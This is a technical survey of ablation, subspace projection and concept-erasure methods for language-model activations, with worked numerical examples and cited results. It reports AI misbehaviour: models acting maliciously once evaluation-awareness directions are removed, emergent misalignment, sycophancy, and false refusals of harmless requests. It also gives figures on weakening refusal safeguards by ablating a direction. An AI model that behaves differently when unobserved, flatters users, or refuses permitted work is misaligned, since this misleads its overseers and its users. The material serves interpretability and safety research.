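The paper explains the collapse by comparing the spread of the numbers that the edit subtracts with the spread of the model's own scores. When the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1, the edit outweighs the model's scores and the same few tokens score highest at every step. The ratio was 1.03 for plain ablation in Gemma-2-9B and 0.50 after the correction. Every other combination of model and method had a ratio of 0.90 or less and collapsed on no more than about 4 per cent of prompts. These results fit the explanation, but the ratio exceeded 1 in only one model. Gemma-2-9B also collapsed on 20 per cent of prompts at three-quarters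 strength, where the average ratio was only about 0.77, so there is no sharp boundary.

The other measure is how many answers to ordinary requests the edit rewrites. Dang and Ngo counted an answer as rewritten if its text was less than 50 per cent similar to the unedited answer. The table gives the results for the four models with the most overlap.

| Model | Overlap ω | Full ablation | With offset | Centered Ablation |
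|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.315 | 87.5% | 69.7% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.332 | 45.8% | 72.8% | 33.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.438 | 44.2% | 71.7% | 25.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.471 | 73.2% | 72.2% | 32.8% |

Centered Ablation preserved 12 to 40 percentage points more of the benign answers than full ablation did in these models. In the four Qwen models, where the overlap was 0.125 or less, the difference was at most 5 points. Ranking the eight models by overlap, which can be computed before the model generates anything, gave almost the same order as ranking them by this difference.

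The offset did surprisingly badly in three of the four models, although it also gives benign text an average change of zero. This is because individual benign states differ from the average. For example, the state (4, 0, 4) points the same way as the benign mean but is twice as long. Its coordinate along v is 2.4, so the offset version subtracts 1.2v from it. Centered Ablation does not change it, because its coordinate along u is zero. The offset used here was also fitted at the end of the prompt and applied at the last layer, while Marshall and colleagues worked at a middle layer, so the comparison doesn't settle which method is better at a middle layer.

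When another model compared the edited and unedited answers, the two usually did about equally well. The exception was the offset in Gemma-2-9B, where the edited answer lost 28 per cent of comparisons and won 4.5 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, moved by at most 0.7 points for any model and method, even where an edit rewrote most free-form answers, so the test evidently reveals little about this kind of side effect.

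Correcting the baseline doesn't guarantee that the edit removes the concept. Dang and Ngo repeated the procedure with directions for happiness, sadness, anger and fear in stories. The overlap again predicted how much the correction would reduce side effects, but full-strength edits barely changed a judge model's ratings of the emotion. At three times full strength, Centered Ablation removed 60 per cent of the emotion's words but lowered the judged emotion by only 19 points, and it rewrote more than half of unrelated answers. An emotion is spread over a whole story, while an edit to the final scores mainly changes the choice of words. The direction for anger mostly affected the punctuation of shouted dialogue, and removing that direction moved the anger into the narration.

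### A common scale for replacement values

Ahmad and colleagues offer a way to compare zero, means and resampled values directly. They paired each true statement with a false one that differs in a single detail. Suppose that a neuron carrying the verdict has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two values and Δ = a′ − a. A replacement value c then corresponds to a dose of

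λ = 2(m − c)/Δ.

The dose is +1 if the activation keeps its original value, 0 if it moves to the pair's midpoint, and −1 if it takes the partner's value. For a pair with activations 8 and 2, setting the first activation to 8, 5 or 2 gives a dose of +1, 0 or −1, respectively.

| Replacement value | Dose for the statement at 8 | Dose for the statement at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
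| 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 0 | −1.67 | +1.67 |

Replacing 8 with zero gives λ = 2 × 5/(−6) = −1.67, which is past the opposite class. Replacing 2 with zero moves the statement further into its own class. Both statements then have the same activation, so this neuron no longer provides later components with any information that distinguishes them. But neither kind of statement normally produces an activation of zero, and this unusual value also affects the later components.

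Mean ablation is neutral on average if the set of prompts is balanced, but not for every pair. If the dataset mean is 5 and a pair has activations 7 and 6, replacing the 7 with the mean gives a dose of −3. Ahmad and colleagues found doses with magnitudes as large as 5.1. If a fraction q of an unbalanced set belongs to the same class as the statement, the average dose is 2q − 1. Resampling from a balanced set is about equally likely to draw a value from the same class, which changes almost nothing, or from the other class, which swaps the verdict signal.

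"Neutral" can mean either the benign mean or the midpoint between the two group means. In the running example, the groups average 6.2 and 1.2. On this scale, moving a reply from 6.2 to the benign mean of 1.2 is a dose of −1, and moving it to the midpoint of 3.7 is a dose of 0. If the concept is a behaviour that most text lacks, the benign mean is the sensible baseline, and a dose of −1 is appropriate. If the concept has two opposite poles, such as true and false, moving from one pole to the other reverses the verdict, and only the midpoint removes the verdict.

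### Counterweights and apparent self-repair

The dose scale leads to a new account of self-repair. For the 68 of 81 later directions that responded reliably to the dose, Ahmad and colleagues found that the contribution to the verdict was approximately

E = b + γλ,

where E is the direction's effect on the gap between the scores for the correct and incorrect answers, b is the part that doesn't depend on the edited neurons and γ is a fixed slope. The slope was positive for 16 directions, which they call relays because they pass the signal on. It was negative for the other 52, which they call counterweights. They had chosen the directions for their connection with words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may be different elsewhere in the model.

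One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral-7B (counting from zero) has b ≈ −0.39 and γ ≈ −0.40. It lowers the gap by 0.79 in the unedited model (λ = +1) and by 0.39 at λ = 0, and its contribution is about zero at λ = −1. Deleting the verdict signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.40, because there is less signal for it to counteract. A researcher who compared the neuron before and after the deletion might mistake this change for the neuron compensating for the deletion.

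On this account, the apparent repair doesn't require any mechanism in the model that detects the damage or switches on a backup. The amount of apparent repair depends on the replacement value, since the same neuron improves by 0.40 at the midpoint and by 0.80 at full inversion. It also varies from draw to draw under resampling, which may explain some of the noise in earlier studies of self-repair.

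Other results also support the idea that the opposition is there from the start. Ahmad and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of the four models from before instruction tuning. They could also partly predict the size of the slope from the weights alone, by measuring how closely the edited neurons' outputs align with what the later component reads. The rank correlation was between 0.55 and 0.82, depending on the model. In GPT-2 Small's well-studied circuit for identifying who receives something in a sentence, seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the law, and all seven were counterweights.

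Opposition of this kind seems to be common. Oskin added up the contributions to the predicted token's score in eighteen models and found that those that lowered it typically came to seven times the net total. Oskin attributes this mostly to maintaining the residual stream, not to components that promote a rival answer, so the result doesn't show that the counterweights Ahmad and colleagues describe exist everywhere.

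The evidence for the linear law covers only doses between −1 and +1. Outside this range, where zero ablation often falls, the response levels off, as in the example with 8 and 2. The main experiments also cover only one task and measure the verdict at a single token. They don't rule out self-repair in the original sense, in which a component that is inactive in the normal model becomes active only after an ablation.

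## Removing a subspace of several directions

Some concepts occupy more than one direction. The circle of weekdays mentioned earlier lies in a plane, so ablating one direction in it only flattens the circle onto a line, where most of the days still have different positions. Removing the weekday completely requires deleting the part of the state that lies in the plane. In general, subspace projection deletes the part of the state that lies in the span of several directions, the set of all vectors made by adding multiples of those directions.

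To write this as a formula, choose k vectors that span the subspace, each of length one and all at right angles to one another. Such a set is an orthonormal basis. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix Q, the edit is

h′ = h − QQᵀh.

Here Qᵀh contains the k coordinates of h along the basis vectors, and multiplying it by Q gives the part of h to subtract. If Q has only one column, this is full ablation. As with full ablation, a second application changes nothing, and no smaller change to h removes its component in the subspace. The weight edit also works, with I − QQᵀ in place of I − vvᵀ. For a baseline other than zero, the part to subtract is QQᵀ(h − μ), where μ is the average neutral state.

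### Overlapping directions

A common error is to ablate several directions one after another when they are not at right angles, because a later step can put back a component that an earlier step removed. For example, let u = (1, 0, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), whose dot product is 0.6, and let the state be h = (2, 1, 1). Removing u gives (0, 1, 1), which has a coordinate of 0.8 along v. Removing v then subtracts (0.48, 0.64, 0) and gives (−0.48, 0.36, 1), which has a component of −0.48 along u.

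| Method | Result | Coordinate along u | Coordinate along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove u, then v | (−0.48, 0.36, 1) | −0.48 | 0 |
| Remove v, then u | (0, −0.6, 1) | 0 | −0.48 |
| Subtract both original components at once | (−1.2, −0.6, 1) | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Use an orthonormal basis | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The third row shows the formula's result when the columns of Q are u and v themselves. The formula then subtracts their shared part twice.

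Repeating the first method shrinks the error, because each further round multiplies what remains in the plane by (u·v)², which is 0.36 in this example. Applying the edit at dozens of layers can therefore make the mistake hard to notice, unless the directions are nearly parallel. With a dot product of 0.95, the factor is 0.90.

QR decomposition, a standard routine in numerical software, produces a suitable Q. It keeps the first direction and subtracts from each later direction its components along the earlier ones. In the example, v − 0.6u = (0, 0.8, 0), and dividing this vector by its length gives (0, 1, 0). The basis is then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so QQᵀh = (2, 1, 0) and the edited state is (0, 0, 1).

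Singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a different basis for the same plane, and hence the same edit. It also gives each basis vector a singular value, which shows how strongly the original directions point that way. For u and v, the singular values are 1.26 and 0.63. If the dot product were 0.99, they would be 1.41 and 0.10, a sign that the two directions are nearly one direction measured twice. QR would turn the tiny difference between them into a full basis vector, and the edit would delete a dimension that might be only noise. With SVD, a researcher can drop basis vectors with small singular values.

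### Iterative nullspace projection

Much of the theory of subspace removal comes from research on concept erasure, which tries to make a concept unrecoverable from a vector while changing the vector as little as possible. Early work removed gender from word vectors by projecting out directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "he" and "she". *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) learned the directions from data instead. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction that the classifier uses, and repeats this on the result until no classifier does better than guessing.

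After 35 rounds on a set of word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. The error described above does not arise here, because each classifier trains on vectors with no component along the earlier directions, so its own direction is orthogonal to them.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions. But *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports comparable protection against linear classifiers from a single projection along the difference in means, with less disturbance to the similarities between other words. The number of rounds therefore depends more on the method than on the concept.

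In the four example replies, a classifier can separate the two groups perfectly by adding the first two entries of each state. The sum is 9 for both replies with the behaviour and 2 for both without it. The classifier's direction is (1, 1, 0), scaled to length one. Removing that direction moves the group averages from (5, 4, 2) and (2, 0, 2) to (0.5, −0.5, 2) and (1, −1, 2). The averages still differ, so a second classifier can still find a difference between the groups.

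### LEACE and its guarantee

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, proves that no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average state. This holds for any convex loss function, including the one used in logistic regression.

One half of the proof starts from the fact that a linear classifier's average score over a class equals its score at the class's average state. Because the loss is convex, the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that average score. If all classes share one average state, the average score is the same for every class, so the classifier can do no better than giving every state the same score.

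With two classes, full ablation along the difference in means already provides this guarantee on the data used to compute that direction, because the class averages differ only along it and ablation makes them equal. With more classes, the edit must remove every difference between the class averages, which span at most one fewer direction than there are classes.

Many edits equalize the averages, and LEACE is the one that changes the states least, measured by average squared distance, among all edits that multiply the state by a matrix and add a constant. Its formula is

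r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average of all the states. W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the states so that they vary equally in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated. P is the orthogonal projection onto the part of the whitened space that correlates with the labels, and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, undoes the whitening.

For two classes, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [a·(h − μ) / a·δ] δ, with a = Σ⁺δ,

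where δ is the difference between the two class averages, Σ is the covariance matrix of the states and Σ⁺ is its pseudoinverse. LEACE still moves the state along the difference in means, but it decides how far by reading the state along a different vector, a. Full ablation uses one vector for both jobs. Dividing by the covariance makes a less sensitive to variation that has nothing to do with the label.

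In the four replies, δ = (3, 4, 0) and a is a multiple of (1, 1, 0), the perfect classifier from before. Along (1, 1, 0), the average reading is 5.5 and δ has a reading of 7. A reply with the behaviour has a reading of 9, which is 3.5 above the average, so LEACE subtracts 3.5/7 = 0.5 times δ from it. LEACE adds the same amount to a reply without the behaviour. The last column of the table uses the average of the replies without the behaviour in place of μ.

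| Reply | Original | Full ablation | LEACE | With benign mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the behaviour | (4, 5, 1) | (0.16, −0.12, 1) | (2.5, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| With the behaviour | (6, 3, 3) | (2.4, −1.8, 3) | (4.5, 1, 3) | (3, −1, 3) |
| Without it | (1, 1, 2) | (0.16, −0.12, 2) | (2.5, 3, 2) | (1, 1, 2) |
| Without it | (3, −1, 2) | (2.4, −1.8, 2) | (4.5, 1, 2) | (3, −1, 2) |
| Average squared change | | 19.98 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

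All three edits equalize the group averages. LEACE makes the smallest change overall but moves the benign replies halfway towards the others. The last version makes a larger total change but leaves the benign replies unchanged, which is preferable when the aim is to restrain a behaviour. Real data wouldn't give such a clean result, since a perfect reading is easy to find with only four points.

The difference between LEACE and a plain projection can be large. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Spectral Attribute Removal, an orthogonal projection with no offset that gives the same guarantee, raised it to 3.24. A model that ignored context and predicted tokens only from how common they are would have a loss of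 2.90. Anyone who had used only the orthogonal projection would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### What linear erasure leaves behind

None of the edits in the table above changes the third entry. Its average is 2 in both groups, so a linear classifier cannot use it, but its distance from 2 still identifies the behaviour perfectly. Two neurons of the most common kind can compute that distance, and a language model's layers contain thousands. In the word-vector experiment, a small nonlinear network recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy after nullspace projection had reduced the linear classifier to chance.

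The guarantee is limited even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still help rank examples when both classes have the same average. Suppose three states of one class score −1, −1 and 2, and three states of the other all score 0. Both averages are zero, yet a cut-off at −0.5 sorts five of the six correctly. The guarantee also applies only to the data as a whole. Ravfogel and colleagues note that gender may be recoverable among the nurses in a set of biographies even when the set reveals nothing about gender overall.

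Some newer methods target nonlinear information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found that earlier nonlinear methods still leaked the concept to a suitable classifier. Their method trains a series of encoders, each of which weakens the statistical dependence between the vector and the concept a little further. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that their method erases a concept completely if training reaches its ideal solution and the concept is statistically independent of everything else in the vector. Real concepts rarely meet the second condition exactly, but small departures from it did little damage in a simulation.

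These methods replace the state with a new encoding, which a language model's later layers couldn't read without a decoder. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) is closer to subspace projection. Its method learns which dimensions to keep, and the concept becomes steadily harder to recover as fewer are kept. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the vector, unless we know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the information could be encrypted.

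Later layers can also restore the concept after it has been erased. Fitting an eraser for each layer of the original model and then applying them all together may fail, because each edit changes the states that the following layers produce. The part-of-speech experiment therefore used concept scrubbing, which fits and applies the eraser for the first layer, runs the edited states through that layer, then fits the eraser for the next. This removes linear information about the concept from the input to each layer, but the layer can still use nonlinear information about it.

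### How many directions to remove

For labelled data, the theory gives the minimum number of directions to remove, which is one for two classes and up to 17 for the 18 parts of speech. In an experiment on the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 and still left some of the information. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the two methods would lead to different conclusions about where the model uses parts of speech. Deleting hundreds of dimensions is likely to damage much more than the target information.

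One direction may still be too few if the concept takes another form on new data, or if the direction comes from a classifier instead of a difference in means. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes could still fully decode whether a statement was true after the researchers removed one direction. Removing more helped only up to a point. At layer 24, the decoding score was 0.913 after removing four directions but 0.997 after removing eight, where noise alone could produce about 0.58. If the eight directions include the four, removing the extra ones can't add information, so the rise probably comes from how the researchers fitted the directions or the probes.

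The usual control is to remove a random subspace of the same size. In LLaMA 7B, erasing random subspaces with as many dimensions as the part-of-speech subspace left the loss at 0.69, so the damage from erasing the part-of-speech subspace didn't come just from losing that many dimensions. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) uses the same control on a subspace through which researchers could change a model's answers to sums. Removing a nine-dimensional part of it tied to the output of digits almost eliminated their ability to change the answers in all four test conditions. Removing nine random dimensions preserved much of that ability, with scores between 0.34 and 0.79.

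A random subspace is a weak control, however, because it contains so little of the state. In a space of d dimensions, k random directions hold on average only k/d of a state's squared length, which is about a quarter of one per cent for 10 directions out of 4,096. This can distort a comparison. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), ablating a concept's direction reduced the separation between groups by 66.3 per cent on average, while ablating a random direction reduced it by about 1/d. The ratio of these reductions would be about 660 in a model with 1,000 dimensions and twice that in a model with 2,000, even though ablating the concept direction works equally well in both. A stricter control also matches the size of the change, by moving each state in a random direction as far as the ablation moves it.

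### Cones of truth directions

A concept cone is a set of directions that all influence the same behaviour. It consists of every combination of k orthonormal vectors with weights of zero or more, so in a plane it is the wedge between two perpendicular vectors. Wollschläger and colleagues introduced cones in work on refusal. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) looked for them in the representation of factual truth.

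They gave five models simple statements about cities, chemical elements and animals and let them answer only "Yes" or "No". For each cone, they trained the basis vectors so that adding a vector would turn "No" into "Yes" on false statements, ablating it would turn "Yes" into "No" on true ones, and neither would change the answers to unrelated instructions much. They then sampled 64 directions from inside the cone and measured how often ablating a direction flipped a correct answer.

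| Dimensions of the cone | Gemma 2B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Gemma 9B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two | 100% | 45.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Three | 53.7% | 67.2% | 100% | 100% | 98.6% |
| Four | 43.1% | 78.9% | 100% | 98.6% | 91.2% |
| Five | 27.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 97.3% | 100% |

In the three larger models, almost every direction in a five-dimensional cone worked. In Gemma 9B, only one basis vector in each cone overlapped with the difference in means, with a cosine of at most 0.23. The difference-in-means direction is therefore one of many that can change the answer.

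These results don't show that an edit has to remove all five dimensions, because each test ablated a single direction, and in every model one direction was enough to flip nearly all the answers. A direction that represents answering "yes" rather than truth would also meet the training conditions, since adding it produces "Yes" and removing it produces "No". Yu and colleagues found no usable cone for sentiment or toxicity.

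### A different subspace for every token

So far, the same subspace has been removed from every state. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which removes a different subspace at each token. They computed a direction for every token in the vocabulary that captures how changing the state at a given layer affects, on average, the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. They call these directions J-lens vectors, after the Jacobian matrix of derivatives used to compute them. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 works out how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the vector for "spider" is active in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

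The J-lens vectors span nearly the whole residual stream, so projecting out their span would delete almost everything. But only about 25 are active at once, and these account for less than a tenth of the variation in the states. At each token position, Gurnee and colleagues removed the state's components along the ten most active vectors, across a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disturb its reasoning but not its choice of words. J-lens vectors can overlap, so removing the components along all ten exactly requires an orthonormal basis for their span.

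The strongest version of the edit, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions like the one about the spider from near perfect to near zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification or finding an answer in a given passage. Performance on translation, summarization and sonnet writing fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school math problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly, presumably because the written steps served the same function as the deleted components.

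Gurnee and colleagues also applied the edit while models described their stream of consciousness. The descriptions stayed fluent but became detached and mechanical, while random changes of the same size had little effect. Descriptions of another person's feelings became just as flat, so the loss wasn't specific to the models' accounts of themselves. In safety tests, removing the vectors related to being evaluated could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had otherwise not shown.

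These experiments show that a small, changing part of the state can matter a lot for some tasks and very little for others. They also show that removing it has side effects, because the same few directions serve many purposes.

### Removing a subspace during training

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) used subspace projection to control what a model learns. Their method, concept ablation fine-tuning, deals with cases where training on a narrow task has unwanted effects elsewhere. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

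The method first looks for directions that training would change, for example by comparing the model's states before and after an ordinary training run and extracting the main directions of difference. A person or another model then interprets these directions and selects the ones that represent the unwanted concept. Training restarts from the original model with the selected subspace projected out of its states. After training, the model runs without the projection.

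The projection P = I − QQᵀ replaces each state h with Ph, so later layers can't use the subspace. It also multiplies the gradient flowing back through the state by P, so training doesn't push earlier layers to write to the subspace. In tests on a Qwen and a Mistral model, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without making the models worse at the task they were trained on.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes two limits of its method. The directions must be selected by interpretation, because ablating the leading directions of difference without this step removed the misalignment but also destroyed the model's ability to do the intended task. Adding 100 harmless examples to the training data achieved the same result as the method, so the method is mainly useful when one can't change the data.

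A more basic objection is that the residual stream has no natural origin, so zeroing a subspace may steer the model towards a behaviour or away from it, depending on where the states started. Chen and colleagues (2025), who developed persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy, observed that the original model's states had negative coordinates along these two directions. Moving a coordinate from −2 to 0 has the same effect as adding 2v, so the projection would push the model towards the trait during training. This could still reduce the trait in the finished model, though not for the intended reason, because the push leaves less of the trait for the model to learn and disappears after training.

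Casademunt and colleagues replied that any constant would stop the model from using the subspace, and that they had settled for an arbitrary one. They then tested the effects of changing the states and blocking the training signal separately. When they changed the states but let the training signal through, one model did almost as well as with the full method, while the other became as misaligned as under ordinary training. In the second model, blocking only the training signal recovered most of the benefit. Chen and colleagues' explanation may therefore account for much of the effect in the first model but not the second. Replacing the coordinates with their averages in the original model would remove most of the push and make the results easier to interpret.

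Further training can also restore a removed concept outside the deleted subspace. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a simple linear network in which this is the only way to regain a useful concept after projection. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports signs of similar rerouting in language models, though it penalizes changes in selected features instead of projecting them out. The penalty cut emergent misalignment by up to 95 per cent, but the misalignment returned with longer training.

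## Why full ablation can remove benign uses of a feature

Full ablation sets the coordinate along v to zero in every state, so the model loses everything it used that coordinate for, including anything useful. The model may use a single feature for both benign and unwanted purposes, at different levels, or it may have separate features for the two purposes that the researcher's direction mixes together. The damage can look the same in the output, but a better estimate of the direction helps only in the second case.

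### One feature at two levels

Suppose v represents warmth towards the user. A moderate amount makes replies polite, and a large amount makes them flattering. The coordinate along v averages 3 in polite replies and 7 in flattering ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. It is 0 in text that doesn't involve warmth, such as computer code.

Full ablation sets all of these coordinates to zero. This removes the flattery but also the politeness, because later layers now receive the same coordinate for a polite reply as for code. The coordinate also no longer distinguishes a cool reply (2) from a friendly one (4).

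Here ablation removes useful variation, which a constant can't restore. With a nonzero baseline, it removes a constant that carries no information, so adding the constant back repairs the damage. Setting every coordinate to 3 instead of 0 reduces the average squared change to polite replies from 10 to 1, but it makes all replies equally warm and adds warmth to the code. The table compares the edits covered so far.

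| Edit | Code (0) | Cool (2) | Polite (3) | Friendly (4) | Flattering (7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset to 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ablation at strength 4/7 | 0 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.71 | 3 |
| Additive steering by −4 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |

The last three edits all lower the flattering reply to the level of a polite one, and all three disturb the benign text in some way. Other settings wouldn't avoid this, because each edit in the table replaces the coordinate p with mp + n for some fixed m and n. Moving 7 to 3 while leaving 3 unchanged requires 7m + n = 3 and 3m + n = 3. The only solution is m = 0 and n = 3, which is the reset, and it erases the differences among polite replies. Keeping those differences requires an edit that treats high coordinates differently from low ones, as a cap does. Such an edit works only if the unwanted and benign uses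 have different coordinates. If an angel persona and a demon persona had the same coordinate, for example, no edit based on that coordinate alone could separate them.

The difference in means doesn't show whether benign text also uses a feature. Subtracting the polite average from the flattering one gives 4v, and the groups are four standard deviations apart. Both numbers would be the same if polite replies averaged 0 along v and flattering ones averaged 4, but ablation would then do little harm. To find out whether benign text uses the direction, a researcher has to compare different kinds of benign text.

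### A direction that mixes two features

Now suppose that the model has a feature t for flattery and a separate feature b for agreeing with the user. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. If the flattering examples also agree with the user more often than the others do, the difference in means will contain some of each feature. Let the result be

v = 0.8t + 0.6b,

which has length one because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1.

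Take a reply that agrees with the user and contains no flattery, with the state 10b. Its coordinate along v is 6, so full ablation subtracts 6v = 4.8t + 3.6b and leaves

6.4b − 4.8t.

The reply has lost over a third of its agreement, and its flattery component is now negative. Later layers might treat that negative value as coldness, or it might never have occurred in training. The edit also fails to remove all the flattery it targets. A state of 10t has a coordinate of 8 and becomes 3.6t − 4.8b, so 36 per cent of the flattery remains and the reply now leans towards disagreement.

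When the overlap is small, the false reading along the target is the larger of the two side effects, because it shrinks in proportion to the overlap while the benign loss shrinks with its square. If v·b is 0.1 instead of 0.6, ablation removes only 0.1 from the benign component of the state 10b but adds about −1 along the target.

In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Frank (2026) found that this kind of mixing depends on the examples. Frank compared two directions in several open-weight models. One separated questions that are politically sensitive in China from matched controls, and the other separated harmful requests from harmless ones. At an early layer of GLM-4-9B, the cosine between the two was 0.93 when the political questions covered a few narrow topics and 0.16 when they covered more. In Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine was 0.83 with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and 0.06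 with 120 pairs. The model stayed the same in each comparison, so an apparent overlap between two concepts may come entirely from the choice or number of prompts. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs.

### Evidence from sycophancy

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is a useful test case because it has a benign counterpart. A model should agree with a user who is right and change its answer when the user offers good evidence.

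Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested whether steering against sycophancy also affects justified agreement. Buchan subtracted Llama-3-8B's average state before agreeing from its average state before disagreeing, and added the resulting direction to the model's states as it wrote. On some topics, the unedited model agreed with both of two contradictory opinions, such as that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering cut agreement on these topics by 89 per cent. It also cut agreement with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 per cent. Agreement had started at similar levels, 93 per cent on the opinion topics and 96 per cent on the facts. When the question was worded neutrally, steering at half the strength cut agreement with the facts from 100 to 70 per cent.

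Testing only false statements would have hidden this side effect, because the model already rejected nearly all of them. Buchan also found that states before sycophantic agreement and states before factual agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped about equally with both. We would expect this from a direction that mixes the two, since Buchan had compared agreement in general with disagreement in general, without singling out the sycophantic kind.

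*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) instead finds separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the sycophantic agreement direction changed sycophancy moderately and barely changed genuine agreement. Choosing the groups more carefully might therefore have removed much of the side effect that Buchan found, though the two studies used different models.

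Responding to pressure and responding to evidence may be harder to separate. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) asked four models questions and followed each answer with a second message. If the first answer was right, the message only suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the message gave a reference note with supporting evidence. Llama-3.1-8B gave up a right answer under pressure 70.5 per cent of the time on average, and corrected a wrong one after seeing evidence 60.7 per cent of the time.

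Training against one behaviour often damaged the other. On a set of fact-checking questions, training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure reduced how often it gave in by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Ma and colleagues then computed a direction for each behaviour. The cosine between the two directions ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across all combinations of model and dataset. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to one behaviour were also among the top 50 for the other, depending on the model.

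These results suggest that the model partly uses one mechanism for both, but the cosines probably overstate the overlap. Ma and colleagues computed both directions by subtracting the state without a second message from the state with one, so both include whatever the model represents when a user sends any second message. None of these three studies tested ablation, and its side effects could be larger or smaller. But ablation would use the same kind of direction, so the same overlap would affect it.

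### Cleaning a direction

If a direction is a mixture, we can remove the benign part from the direction before using it to edit the states:

v_clean = v − (v·b)b,

divided by its length. In the example this gives 0.8t + 0.6b − 0.6b = 0.8t, which becomes t after scaling. Ablating t leaves the state 10b unchanged and removes 10t completely.

To protect several benign directions, let the columns of Q be an orthonormal basis for their span. Then v_clean = v − QQᵀv, again divided by its length. This is subspace projection applied to the direction v instead of the state.

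Frank uses a variant called ridge residualization, which accepts overlapping benign vectors. Put the vectors to protect in the columns of a matrix A and compute

w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀv and v_clean = v − Aw.

Aw is close to the linear combination of the protected vectors that best approximates v, so subtracting it from v leaves a vector nearly orthogonal to them. The small constant λ, which Frank sets to 0.01, keeps the weights w stable when some protected vectors nearly coincide. With the single benign feature b, w is 0.6/1.01 ≈ 0.594, so an overlap of about 0.006 remains. A final projection removes any remaining overlap.

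Frank protected five abilities: maths, coding, reasoning, writing and safety. Each ability contributed two vectors, the average state over eight prompts and the main axis along which those states varied. Cleaning reduced the overlap between the political direction and these vectors from about 7 per cent to about zero. In the toy example, an overlap of 0.07 would give the state 10b a false reading of −0.7 along the target.

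It is unclear how much this helped. Frank recorded results for both the raw and the cleaned direction in only one model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, and the refusal rates were identical at every layer. Cleaning therefore didn't weaken the edit, but refusal rates don't measure whether it protected the five abilities. Eight prompts per ability is also very few, since Frank found that eight pairs can produce a badly wrong direction. Because all average states share a large common mean, protecting five of them probably also removes most of that mean from v, much as Centered Ablation does. If so, some of any benefit would come from correcting the baseline.

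Research on false refusals gives clearer evidence that cleaning can work. Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce these refusals without weakening warranted ones. They used difference in means to find one direction for false refusals and another for warranted refusals, then cleaned the first against the second. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B.

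| Direction ablated | Harmful requests answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% |
| False refusal, as first estimated | 46.1% | 100% |
| False refusal, cleaned | 3.1% | 65.6% |

Without cleaning, the edit removed much of the model's warranted caution. Cleaning preserved nearly all of that caution but left about 40 per cent of the false refusals in place. Across the five models Wang and colleagues tested, general knowledge and reasoning scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

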